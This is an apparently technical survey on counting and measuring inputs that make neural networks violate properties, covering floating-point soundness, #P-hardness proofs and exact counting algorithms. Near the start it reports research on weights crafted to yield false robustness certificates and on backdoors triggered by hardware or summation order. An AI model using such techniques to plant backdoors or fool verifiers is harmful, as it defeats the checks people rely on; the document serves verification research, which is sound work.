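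The band usually has little effect on a violation rate. If rounding changes the output of the original strip network by at most a millionth, the rate by area stays between 0.9973% and 0.9977%. But the same error can overturn an UNSAT verdict, which claims that no input violates the property, because a single violating input disproves it.

Later experiments on trained networks agree with this. Manino and colleagues translated networks from a verification competition into C code, reran the known counterexamples in 32-bit arithmetic, and still reproduced a violation for 206 of 208 properties. Murray attacked a certifier that bounds how fast a network's output can change and compares this bound with the lead of the winning class. The certifier uses exact arithmetic and has been formally proved correct, but the proof assumes that the network is exact too. Murray found false certificates for three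 32-bit networks, but only for input changes between 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. At the distances that people normally certify, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found none.

The errors can be much larger if someone chooses the weights to produce them. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and made the output layer subtract the contribution again. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding loses part of the signal. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates on a dataset of clothing images and 370 on CIFAR-10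 (7.9% of the certified images there). These counts are lower bounds, because the search can miss counterexamples.

### When the order of operations decides

Floating-point addition can give different results in different orders. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, because the gap between neighbouring numbers there is 2. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, the result is 1.

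Suppose a hidden unit computes this sum and a large weight connects it to the output. Two machines that add in different orders can then have violation rates of 0% and 100% with the same weights and inputs. A verifier that works over the real numbers always gets 1 for the sum, so its answer is correct for only one of the two machines.

In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that exploit such differences. As Murray describes, they planted backdoors triggered by features of the execution environment, such as its order of summation or precision, rather than by a special input. Jia and Rinard had to search for inputs close to a boundary, but moving a network with such a backdoor to different hardware or software can be enough to activate it.

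The order can also vary on a single system. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check a network's results within a tolerance, traces this variation to changing summation orders, software that merges several operations into one, and the scheduling of parallel work. Some systems remove the variation, but they run more slowly and take more engineering effort. Without these measures, an input near the boundary can violate the property on one run and satisfy it on the next.

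An exact float count is therefore defined only for a fixed execution environment. Besides the weights and the property, it depends on the number format, the rounding rule, the treatment of subnormals, the order of every sum and the code for functions such as the exponential. The volume for the real-number model depends only on the weights and the property, but it describes the deployed network only approximately.

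### Verifying the program bit by bit

Bit-precise verification starts from such a fixed description. The tool translates the program's operations, including the rounding, into a logical formula about bits and uses a solver to check whether any input leads to a violation. A correct answer applies to the program as it runs if the compiler and hardware follow the same rules.

Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give a small example of what this can catch. Their network has the output

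f = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) + max(0, x₁ + 4x₂)

and must never fall below 2.7. At (0.749, 0.498) the exact output is 2.745, which is allowed. In a fixed-point format with six bits after the point, the output is about 2.69, which is a violation. This happens if the machine rounds both inputs down, to 47/64 and 31/64. If it rounded them to the nearest value instead, they would become 0.75 and 0.5, and the output would be 2.75. So a verifier has to know the rounding rule to give the right verdict.

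Another example from Manino and colleagues is the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of the ReLU. Over the real numbers it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic its value is 0.9375 at x = 15 but drops to 0.93749994 three floats above 15. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing would therefore not hold for the program.

If a network has only one input, a computer can try every float, so no solver is needed. Manino and colleagues did this to establish the correct answers for part of their benchmark. For example, they ran one-input networks on all of the roughly 2.15 billion 32-bit floats from −2 to 3. The same loop could count exactly how many floats break the rule. Two such inputs would give about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs, and trying them all would take almost 150 years at a billion runs per second.

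Solvers don't have to try every input, but they still have difficulty with whole networks. Sena and colleagues reported in 2021 that they could verify networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. Manino and colleagues later tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks, with a limit of 15 minutes per task. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. They solved 42% of the single-layer tasks, but only 3% of those with control networks from the verification competition. The most successful tool, CBMC, was right 371 times and wrong 121 times, and every error was a false alarm. ESBMC was right 162 times and never wrong. It has since given 231 correct and ten incorrect verdicts in the 2025 version, and 114 correct and no incorrect verdicts in the 2026 version.

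Complexity theory does not explain why the tools do so much worse than verifiers for real-number models. Deciding whether a ReLU network over the real numbers breaks a rule on some input is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that a version of the problem for finite-precision networks is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe makes it harder still. Many readers concluded that finite precision makes verification harder.

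Alsmann and colleagues showed in May 2026 that this reading is wrong. If the network's weights are stored in a given format, the problem is still NP-complete, because one can guess an input, run the network on it and check the result. This is true whether the property is made of linear inequalities or refers to individual bits. The harder case arises only when the property refers to individual bits and the number of bits is part of the problem. A request for a million bits takes seven digits to write, but an input in that format is a million bits long, so writing down a guess can take exponentially more space than the problem does. This case is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers with a fixed exponent size. Its exact difficulty for floating-point numbers in general is still open. A deployed network has a known format, so verifying it is in the same worst-case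 complexity class as verification over the reals.

A method that takes less computation keeps the real-number model and adds a bound on the rounding error. Suppose a rule forbids outputs below 0, and the deployed network's output never differs from the exact output by more than δ. Then every input with an exact output below −δ breaks the rule on the machine, and every input with an exact output of δ or more complies. The volumes of inputs with exact outputs below −δ and below δ give a lower and an upper limit, as in the calculation for the strip with an error of a millionth. These limits hold for every execution environment that keeps the error within δ.

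Murray used a bound of this kind to certify robustness. In 64-bit arithmetic, using the bound removed no certificates. In 32-bit arithmetic, the share of MNIST test images that the network classified correctly and the method certified fell from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, although measuring the network at higher precision raised it to 27.52%. Each image took between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop. In 16-bit arithmetic, the error bound was so large that the method certified nothing.

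## Is counting grid points as hard as measuring volume?

In the worst case, the two problems are equally hard. An efficient method for either could also be used to count the solutions of any formula in propositional logic, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do that. The published proof for grid points works when every input is 0 or 1. The published proof sketch for volume has a gap, but a small change to the network closes it. In some special cases the two problems differ in difficulty, and volume is usually easier.

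### Problems that count solutions

"Efficient" here means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, which starts from a formula such as

(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w)

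Each variable is true or false. Each bracket is called a clause and joins three literals, which are variables or negated variables. The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Checking one assignment is quick, but n variables have 2ⁿ assignments. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time.

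#P is the class of matching counting problems. #3-SAT, for example, asks how many assignments satisfy the formula. The count also answers the yes-or-no question, so counting is at least as hard as deciding, and it can be hard even when finding one solution is trivial.

A counting problem is #P-complete if it is in #P and an efficient method for it could be used to solve every other problem in #P efficiently. The usual proof translates #3-SAT into the problem. A translation between NP problems only has to preserve whether a solution exists, so it may turn one solution into five. A solution-preserving reduction pairs the solutions one to one, so both problems have the same count. Marzari and colleagues note that an NP-complete problem does not automatically have a #P-complete counting version, so they had to check that their reduction pairs solutions this way.

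A polynomial-time method for a #P-hard problem would prove that P = NP, which is an open question. #P-hardness does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which claims that 3-SAT takes exponential time and is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP.

### The 2023 proof on 0/1 inputs

Marzari and colleagues use a translation from 3-SAT to neural networks that Katz and colleagues published in 2017 with Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks. The network has one input per variable, set to 1 for true and 0 for false, and three kinds of building blocks, called gadgets.

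The negation gadget computes 1 − x, which swaps 0 and 1.

The disjunction gadget handles one clause. If the values of its literals are q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

c = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

If all three literals are 0, c is 0. If at least one of them is 1, the sum is at least 1, the ReLU returns 0, and c is 1.

The conjunction gadget adds the results of the m clauses. On 0/1 inputs, the total is m exactly when every clause is true. An output of m violates the property, so the violating inputs are exactly the satisfying assignments. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that #3-SAT is #P-complete, so counting violating inputs is #P-hard.

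Marzari and colleagues assume 0/1 inputs "for simplicity" and add that a finer discretization can relax this assumption. They also state that any input with output m must consist of 0s and 1s, which is false once other values are allowed. For the clause (x or y or z), the input (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) sums to 1, so the gadget accepts it.

Over the whole cube, the gadget accepts every input with x + y + z ≥ 1. It rejects only a corner pyramid of volume 1/6, so it accepts 5/6 of the cube, whereas the clause is true for 7/8 of the assignments. The table compares this with two formulas that have no solutions.

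| Formula | Share of 0/1 inputs accepted | Share of grid points accepted, h = 0.1 | Share of volume accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x or y or z) | 87.5% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| (x or x or x) and (not x or not x or not x) | 0% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| All eight possible clauses on x, y and z | 0% | 17.4% | 16.7% |

In the second formula, the first clause accepts x when 3x ≥ 1, and the other accepts it when 3(1 − x) ≥ 1. Every x from 1/3 to 2/3 passes both. The third formula repeats no variable within a clause, as some definitions of 3-SAT require, but it fails in the same way. Its gadgets accept an octahedron around the centre of the cube.

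The gadgets can therefore overestimate or underestimate the share of solutions, and this error already appears on a grid with spacing 0.1. The printed proof covers only 0/1 inputs.

### Excluding the inputs in between

Katz and colleagues did try to rule out intermediate values. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe the attempt and show that it fails. Each input x also goes through the function

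max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1)

where ε is a small constant, and the property requires a result between 0 and ε. The intention was to admit only inputs within ε of 0 or 1. But when x lies between ε and 1 − ε, both terms are 0, so the input passes. In fact every input from 0 to 1 passes.

Sälzer and Lange replace this function with |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which two ReLUs can compute, and require the result to be 0. It is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, so the violating inputs are exactly the satisfying assignments.

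They also give a version with one hidden layer and one output. For n variables, the output is

Σ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σ max(0, 1 − sⱼ)

where the xᵢ are the inputs, each between 0 and 1, and sⱼ is the sum of the three literals in clause j. The first sum is at most n/2 and reaches that value only at a corner of the cube. At a corner, the second sum is the number of false clauses. The output is therefore n/2 at every satisfying assignment and lower everywhere else.

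Sälzer and Lange used these networks for the yes-or-no problem, but the networks also preserve the number of solutions. Using them repairs the 2023 proof for every evenly spaced grid whose values include 0 and 1. Computing |Γ| over real inputs, as in the original definition, is also #P-hard, because |Γ| is finite for these networks and equals the number of solutions.

But they don't show how hard it is to measure volume. The violating inputs are isolated points, so their volume is 0 whether the formula has no solutions or a million.

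### A network whose volume counts solutions

Marzari and Marchesini sketched a proof in May 2026 that computing the exact volume is #P-hard. They start with a network on the unit cube whose output is positive if and only if the input "corresponds to a satisfying assignment", and conclude that measuring the volume of such inputs is equivalent to counting satisfying assignments. They do not specify which assignment an input corresponds to when one of its coordinates is, for example, 0.4. If only the corners of the cube correspond to assignments, no such network exists for a satisfiable formula, because a continuous function that is positive at a corner is also positive at nearby points.

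One way to fill the gap is to push almost every input to 0 or 1 before it reaches the gadgets. Send each input through the ramp

r(x) = max(0, k(x − 1/2) + 1/2) − max(0, k(x − 1/2) − 1/2)

This function is 0 on the left of the interval and 1 on the right, and it rises from 0 to 1 over a stretch of width 1/k around 1/2. Outside that stretch, the original gadgets receive exact 0s and 1s. An output above m − 1/2 counts as a violation, and S is the number of satisfying assignments.

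The inputs with at least one coordinate on a ramp have a total volume of at most n/k. The rest of the cube consists of 2ⁿ equal boxes, one for each assignment, and the network is right about all of them. It follows that

|Vol(Γ) − S/2ⁿ| ≤ n/k

If k = 4n · 2ⁿ, the volume times 2ⁿ is within 1/4 of S, so rounding it gives S exactly. For ten variables, k is 40,960. The weights grow exponentially with n, but each takes only a little more than n binary digits to write down, so the translation is still efficient.

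A different network gives the exact number without steep ramps. It adapts a network that Wurm (2026) uses in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* to study yes-or-no questions. Wurm gives each literal its own ramp, starting at 1/2. In simplified form, the ramps are max(0, x − 1/2) for the literal x and max(0, 1/2 − x) for "not x". At most one of the two is positive, and both are 0 only at x = 1/2.

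The value of each clause is the sum of its three literals' values, which is positive exactly when at least one literal is true after rounding each input to 0 or 1. Wurm's network caps the clause values at 1 and adds them up. A modified network can instead output the smallest clause value, using the identity min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b), with a positive output counting as a violation.

An input now violates the property exactly when it rounds to a satisfying assignment, except perhaps where some coordinate is exactly 1/2, and those inputs have no volume. Each assignment owns a smaller cube with sides of 1/2, so

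Vol(Γ) = S/2ⁿ

The three formulas in the table now give the correct values of 87.5%, 0% and 0%. This also completes Marzari and Marchesini's argument, if we read their "corresponds to" as "rounds to". They use the hidden state in place of the input, so the result applies to recurrent networks if every hidden state in the cube is feasible.

We can use the same network to prove that grid counting is hard. If we divide each input range into an even number of cells and put a grid point at the centre of each, half of the grid values are below 1/2 and half are above. The violation rate on the grid is therefore also exactly S/2ⁿ, however fine the grid is.

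### How much harder could either problem be?

These reductions show that both problems are at least as hard as #3-SAT. Grid counting is also no harder than #3-SAT. A grid point is a list of d numbers, so if each number has 2ᵇ possible values, the point takes d · b binary digits to write down. A computer can run the network on that point in exact arithmetic and check whether it breaks the rule, all in polynomial time. Problems that count how many points pass such a check are in #P, so grid counting is #P-complete.

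The check is harder over the real numbers, even for the yes-or-no problem. Katz and colleagues argued that one can guess a violating input and run the network on it. Sälzer and Lange point out that a real number may have infinitely many digits, so the guess may not be short. They instead guess which hidden units are active. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a violating input with that pattern exists. Their argument also shows that if any input violates the rule, then some violating input has a short description.

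We can also count the activation patterns whose linear regions contain a violating input. This count is in #P because linear programming can check each pattern. But it does not give the volume, since one region may fill half of the cube and another only a tiny part of it.

The exact volume isn't literally in #P, because it is a fraction rather than a count. It may also be too long to write down, since Jim Lawrence showed in *Polytope Volume Computation* (1991) that the volume of a single polytope can require exponentially many digits.

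A short construction shows the same for ReLU networks. Take n "switch" inputs and one more input t, all between 0 and 1. The network turns switch i into a value bᵢ that is 0 up to 1/4 and 1 from 3/4 onward, with a ramp in between. The violation condition excludes inputs with any switch on its ramp. The network then computes

t + Σ 2ⁱ · max(0, t + bᵢ − 1), for i from 0 to n − 1

Each term in the sum is 2ⁱt if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. The result is (1 + B) · t, where B is the whole number whose binary digits are the switch values. If a result below 1 is a violation, t must be less than 1/(1 + B). Adding up all 2ⁿ settings of the switches gives a volume of

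(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/2ⁿ) / 4ⁿ

Any odd prime between 2ⁿ⁻¹ and 2ⁿ appears in only one of these terms, so it cannot cancel and must divide the denominator of the final fraction. With 20 switches, the denominator has more than 200,000 digits, although the network has only about 120 hidden units.

Nobody needs that many digits, and a grid count can supply any reasonable number of them, because the grid rate differs from the volume by at most R · d · h. A network with H hidden units has at most 2ᴴ linear regions, so a spacing of 2⁻⁽ᴴ⁺ᵖ⁾/d gives the volume to within 2⁻ᵖ. If the property has several output conditions, the spacing must be divided by the number of conditions. The spacing is tiny, but writing it down takes only about H + p digits, so one #P count gives the volume to p binary digits.

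In the other direction, we can translate every grid count into a #3-SAT formula and get the number of solutions to that formula from the volume of the rounding network. Knowing the volume to about as many binary digits as the formula has variables is enough. So an efficient method for grid counts would also give volumes to this precision, and vice versa. But the translation changes the network. We can't work out a network's count on a given grid from the volume for that same network, as the thin strips in the earlier examples showed.

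### A single linear function is already hard

Counting grid points and measuring volume can both be hard even when a network has few hidden units. Dyer and Frieze proved in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron* (1988) that computing the exact volume of a single polytope is #P-hard. This is true even when the polytope is the part of a cube on one side of a plane, which is the violating region of a network with no hidden units.

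Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the weights are positive whole numbers, and an output of at most b breaks the rule. If b is at least 0, finding a violating input is easy, because setting every input to 0 works. On a 0/1 grid, each violating input selects weights that add up to at most b. Counting these selections is a standard #P-complete problem, the counting version of the knapsack problem.

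The volume contains the same information in a less obvious form. It is

Vol(Γ) = Σ (−1)^|T| (b − w(T))ⁿ / (n! · w₁w₂⋯wₙ)

The sum runs over every selection T of weights whose total w(T) is below b, and |T| is the number of weights selected. With three weights of 1 and b = 1, the region is the pyramid that the clause gadget rejected. Only the empty selection contributes to the sum, so the volume is 1/6.

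For b between two neighbouring whole numbers u and u + 1, the same selections contribute to the sum, so it is a polynomial in b of degree n. Volumes at n + 1 values of b in this range determine the polynomial. The coefficient of bⁿ is the number of selections with an even number of weights minus the number with an odd number, among those with a total of at most u.

Adding a large constant M to every weight makes it possible to undo the subtraction, because selections of different sizes then have totals in separate ranges. Setting b just above kM + u includes all selections of fewer than k weights, and the number of these selections is known. It also includes those selections of k weights whose original total was at most u, and no others. Repeating this for every k takes (n + 1)² volume computations and gives the full count. An efficient way to measure the volume of the cut cube would therefore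 solve the knapsack counting problem.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found a similar pattern in a broader class of models, which apply a separate function to each input and add up the results. One of their problems is to compute, with some inputs fixed, the share of settings of the others that leave the classification unchanged. This share is a compliance rate, so subtracting it from 1 gives a violation rate. They list the problem as #P-complete for both discrete and continuous inputs.

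Deciding whether any setting changes the classification is often easier than counting the settings that do. If each input has a small fixed set of possible values, deciding this takes polynomial time for every type of model Bassan and colleagues studied. With general discrete or continuous inputs, it is hard when the separate functions are neural networks. Coarse weights can also make counting feasible. For inputs with a few fixed values, Bassan and colleagues give a counting method whose running time grows with the numerical size of the weights, not with the number of digits needed to write them.

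### Where volume is easier

The grid and real-number versions of the problem differ most when we already know which hidden units are active. The network is then one linear function, and the violating region is a convex polytope. Over the real numbers, linear programming can, in polynomial time, find a violating input or prove that none exists. On a grid, the same question becomes integer programming, which is NP-complete.

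For example, suppose four inputs have the weights 12, 17, 23 and 31, and an output between 49.5 and 50.5 is a violation. Violating inputs are easy to find over the real numbers. Setting the first two inputs to 1, the third to 21/23 and the last to 0 gives an output of 50. No input on the 0/1 grid is a violation, because no selection of the four weights adds up to 50. With four weights one can try all 16 selections, but with hundreds of large weights no known method is efficient in every case.

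Sälzer and Lange show that the yes-or-no problem over the reals can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, because one can try every activation pattern. This can't be true for grids unless P = NP, because the example has no ReLUs.

The two problems differ in the same way when an approximate answer is enough. *A Random Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Approximating the Volume of Convex Bodies* (Dyer, Frieze and Kannan, 1991) gives an efficient randomised method for estimating a convex volume to within any chosen percentage of its true value. If a network has only a few linear regions, one can estimate the volume of each violating piece and add the results. The volumes are all positive, so the total has the same percentage accuracy.

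An efficient method of this kind for counting grid points in a polytope would solve integer programming, because it would have to distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 1. It can exist only for special cases, such as polytopes that contain a large enough ball, where the volume is close to the count anyway.

The difference largely disappears if the number of input variables is fixed. An algorithm can then cut a polytope into simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles, and add up their volumes in polynomial time. Alexander Barvinok showed in 1994 that counting the grid points inside a polytope also takes polynomial time in any fixed dimension.

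Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, show how to extend such methods from one polytope to a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit switches on or off along one hyperplane. In d dimensions, N hyperplanes create at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N hyperplanes. For fixed d, this number grows polynomially with N. Ferlez and Shoukry list the regions and solve the yes-or-no problem on each by linear programming. Replacing that step with an exact volume or Barvinok's count would solve the other two problems, again in polynomial time. They prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which compute a maximum of minimums of linear functions.

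A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow here. For a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units in one layer, the limit is about 20 billion regions. That is far below the limit of about 2 × 10³⁸ for an ACAS Xu network, which has the same number of hidden units in six layers. Ferlez and Shoukry also note that rewriting a deep network as a lattice network can make it exponentially larger.

### One input and many layers

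Depth can make both problems hard even with a single input. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study networks with one input, many layers and only a few units per layer. They encode the truth values of n variables as the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For two variables, the four codes are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16.

Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps between the codes, so a continuous function can read the leading digit. The function equals 1 for inputs up to 1/2, rises steadily between 1/2 and 3/4, and equals 3 from 3/4 onward. Multiplying the input by 4 and subtracting the leading digit moves the next digit to the front.

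For each clause, the network goes through all the digits once, setting a flag at the start and clearing it if a digit makes the clause true. A final stage adds the remaining flags, so the output is 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. Three units per layer are enough. Bournez and colleagues conclude that counting how many of the 2ⁿ codes make such a network output 0 is #P-complete.

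With one unit per layer, counting grid points and measuring volume are both easy. The network's output either never decreases or never increases as the input grows, and it has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, where L is the number of layers. The inputs whose output is below a given threshold therefore form a single interval.

The codes are a special set of points, not an evenly spaced grid. For the yes-or-no problem of whether a zero exists, Bournez and colleagues extend their result to all inputs from 0 to 1 by using four units per layer. A filter adds a penalty to inputs away from the codes. Because the filter is continuous, it also lets through some inputs that aren't codes, and a later stage turns these into valid codes. This doesn't affect whether a zero exists, but it can turn several inputs into the same code, so the number of zeros may differ from the number of solutions. Bournez and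 colleagues leave open whether the counting result extends to the whole interval.

Misreading a few inputs matters less for volume than for counting grid points, because a small set of misread inputs hardly changes the volume. If the network may have six units per layer, the steep ramp from earlier is enough to prove hardness. The ramp reads the first binary digit of x. The network then doubles x, subtracts that digit, and applies the ramp again to read the next one. It uses the first n digits as truth values and checks the clauses one at a time, starting again from x for each clause.

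Each doubling spreads the inputs evenly over the interval again, so only a fraction 1/k of them falls on the ramp at each step. Over n steps, the network misreads at most a fraction n/k of all inputs, so the volume again differs from S/2ⁿ by at most n/k, and rounding recovers the number of solutions. If k is at least 2ⁿ, the network correctly reads every point on a grid with one point at the centre of each of 2ⁿ equal cells, so the grid count is exactly S.

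A network with few inputs can therefore still be hard to measure. But the hardness results are for specially built networks, and a trained network of the same size may be much easier to measure.

### Approximate answers

Random sampling works equally well for both versions if an absolute error is acceptable. Draw inputs uniformly from the grid or the continuous region, run the network on each, and report the share of violations. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, which Marzari and Marchesini use for their estimates, shows that

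ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples are enough to be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of one percentage point and 99% confidence, this is about 26,500 samples. The number does not depend on how many inputs or hidden units the network has.

An absolute error bound is of little use when violations are rare. The small test network mentioned at the start has a violation rate of 0.00012%, which is indistinguishable from zero if the estimate is only accurate to within one percentage point. Sampling would find one violation in about 830,000 draws on average.

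Guaranteeing a small relative error instead, such as an answer within 10% of the true rate, is NP-hard for both versions. An estimate with a bounded relative error must be 0 when the true rate is 0 and positive otherwise. For the rounding network, the rate is 0 exactly when the formula has no solutions, so computing such an estimate would solve 3-SAT. The problem remains NP-hard even if the answer can be wrong by a factor of a million, because it must still distinguish a zero rate from a positive one.

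Estimating a count to within a chosen percentage is probably still easier than counting exactly. Work that goes back to Larry Stockmeyer's *The Complexity of Approximate Counting* (1983) shows that a randomised algorithm can make such an estimate for any #P count if it can call a solver for NP problems a polynomial number of times. The same method estimates volume if the grid is fine enough. A decision verifier is such a solver, so in principle a moderate number of SAT and UNSAT verdicts can give a good estimate of how many inputs violate a property.

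## When can violating inputs be counted exactly on a grid?

Exact counting is easy for a network with two or three inputs, because a computer can try every grid point. With more inputs, it is practical only when violations are extremely rare, the boundary of the violating region is simple, the network computes with single bits, or engineers round the inputs coarsely before the network receives them. No known method is fast in every case, since the problem is #P-complete. But the methods' running times depend on different quantities, so one may be practical when another is too slow.

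### Running the network on every grid point

The simplest method is to run the network on each grid point and count the violations. The running time is the number of grid points multiplied by the time for one run, regardless of how many violations there are or how complicated the violating region is. The method works for any kind of network. Engineers can also run the deployed software, so the count reflects rounding errors that a verifier for the real-number model doesn't account for.

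*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) reports running a network on 860,672 inputs in 0.384 seconds on one processor core. The network had five inputs and five hidden layers of 50 units, making it slightly smaller than an ACAS Xu network. The table applies this realistic speed, about 2.2 million runs per second, to several grids.

| Grid | Points | Time on one core |
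|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, two decimal digits | 10,201 | 0.005 seconds |
| Two inputs, three decimal digits | 1,002,001 | 0.4 seconds |
| Three inputs, three decimal digits | 1.0 billion | 7 minutes |
| Five inputs, two decimal digits | 10.5 billion | 78 minutes |
| Five inputs, three decimal digits | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 14 years |
| Small image, each pixel within one level | about 10³⁷⁴ | about 10³⁶⁰ years |

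The image in the last row has 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels. Each pixel may stay the same or become one level darker or lighter, which makes up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images. A black pixel can't become darker, but even two options per pixel would leave about 10²³⁶ images.

A thousand cores could finish the five-input grid with three decimal digits in about five days. An aircraft manufacturer might accept that for one important network, but adding a sixth input would bring the time back up to 14 years.

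With three inputs, checking every grid point is still easy and can be better than sampling. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli drew a million random inputs for their small three-input network and found no violations, although the true rate was 0.00012%. The chance of finding none was about 30%. A grid with three decimal digits per input would contain about 1,200 violating points if the violation rate on the grid is close to the rate by volume, and checking every point on one core would find them all in a few minutes.

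### Excluding violating inputs one at a time

A decision verifier can count violations too, if it is called repeatedly. After each violating input it returns, the user adds a blocking clause, a constraint that excludes this input. On a grid with h = 0.01, the clause that excludes the point (0.25, 0.70) is

x₁ ≤ 0.24 or x₁ ≥ 0.26 or x₂ ≤ 0.69 or x₂ ≥ 0.71

The next call must then return a different grid point. When the verifier returns UNSAT, the number of points it has returned is the grid count. This takes one call per violating input plus one, however many compliant points there are.

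Blocking clauses would need 8,952 calls for the toy network, which has 8,951 violating points. Trying every point takes only 10,201 runs of the network, and a run takes much less time than a call. Marzari and colleagues timed a leading verifier, α-β-CROWN, on five ACAS Xu networks. It took about 8 seconds to find a violation in each of three networks, and 74 and 85 seconds to prove that the other two had none. In 8 seconds, one core could run one of these networks on about 18 million inputs. If every call took 8 seconds, blocking clauses would be faster only when fewer than about one grid point in 18 million violates the property.

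The ACAS Xu networks that break the rule about distant, slow intruders are far from that. The lowest exact violation rate that Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli measured was 0.15%. On a grid of 10¹⁵ points, this would be 1.5 trillion violations, and finding them at 8 seconds each would take about 380,000 years. The actual time per call could be shorter or longer, because a solver can reuse earlier deductions but also has to handle a growing list of clauses.

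Over real inputs, the method never ends if the violating region has positive volume, because each clause removes only one point and leaves the volume unchanged. The user could instead exclude the whole linear region that contains the returned input. There are finitely many linear regions, so the loop would end, but it would produce a list of polytopes, and the user would still have to count the grid points in each one or measure its volume.

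Researchers use this loop as one step of an approximate counting method for binarized neural networks. Baluta and colleagues and, more recently, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) add random constraints that each remove about half of the remaining solutions. Once few enough are left, a solver lists them until it returns UNSAT. If 60 solutions remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440.

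### Splitting the input region into boxes

The exact counter that Marzari and colleagues published in 2023 deals with whole boxes of inputs at a time. It starts with the full input region and does the following:

1. Check with a decision verifier whether the box contains a violating input. If the answer is UNSAT, the box adds nothing to the count.
2. Otherwise, reverse the output condition and check whether the box contains a compliant input. If the answer is UNSAT, every input in the box violates the property, so add all of its grid points to the count.
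3. If the box contains both kinds of input, cut it in half along one input and repeat the procedure on each half.

Any decision verifier will do if it always reaches a correct answer. With an incomplete one, the count can come out too high.

The method does almost all of its work at the boundary of the violating region and little in large areas where the network behaves uniformly. Suppose an input in the unit square violates a property when x₁ > x₂, so the boundary is the diagonal. Halving the square along each axis makes four smaller squares, and the two on the diagonal contain both violating and non-violating inputs. After k rounds of halving, the 2ᵏ squares on the diagonal are still undecided. Their total area is 2⁻ᵏ, which is about 0.1% of the unit square for k = 10 and about 0.0001% for k = 20, but never 0.

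Over the real numbers, the counter therefore never finishes on this example. The same is true of any slanted boundary, because no finite set of boxes fits it exactly. The counter also never finishes on a boundary parallel to an axis, unless a cut falls exactly on it. For example, repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 1 never produces a cut at 1/3.

On a grid, the recursion always ends because repeated cuts eventually isolate every grid point, and a single point either violates the property or doesn't. With 101 values per input, this takes at most seven cuts along each input. The verifier can still treat each box as a continuous range. It may then find violations between grid points and make some unnecessary cuts, but the final count will be correct.

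This contradicts the remark by Marzari and colleagues that their methods would need no grid if the verifier could handle continuous values. Such a verifier can answer both questions for every box, but both answers for the diagonal squares will always be SAT, so the exact counter will keep splitting them and never finish. The remark would hold for a counter that stopped early and reported a lower and an upper limit, or for a verifier that returned the volume of the violating part of a box instead of SAT.

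Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, prove both parts of this for a similar algorithm. If all inputs are categories or whole numbers from a limited range, the algorithm can split them only finitely many times, so it eventually settles every box. With continuous inputs, its lower and upper bounds converge to the true probability but aren't guaranteed to reach it in a finite number of steps. The convergence proof assumes that the output has zero probability of lying exactly on the threshold.

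### How many boxes does the boundary cross?

With d inputs, a flat boundary that crosses the whole region leaves about 2ᵏ⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ boxes undecided after each input's range is halved k times. There are 2ᵏᵈ boxes of that size in total, so splitting reduces the work by a factor of about 2ᵏ. For k = 10, or about three decimal digits of precision, that factor is about 1,000 whatever the number of inputs. This still leaves about a thousand undecided boxes with two inputs and about a trillion with five.

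Saving a factor of 1,000 isn't enough if each box needs a slow verifier. At one second per call, a trillion boxes would take more than 30,000 years, while running the network on every point would take 14 years.

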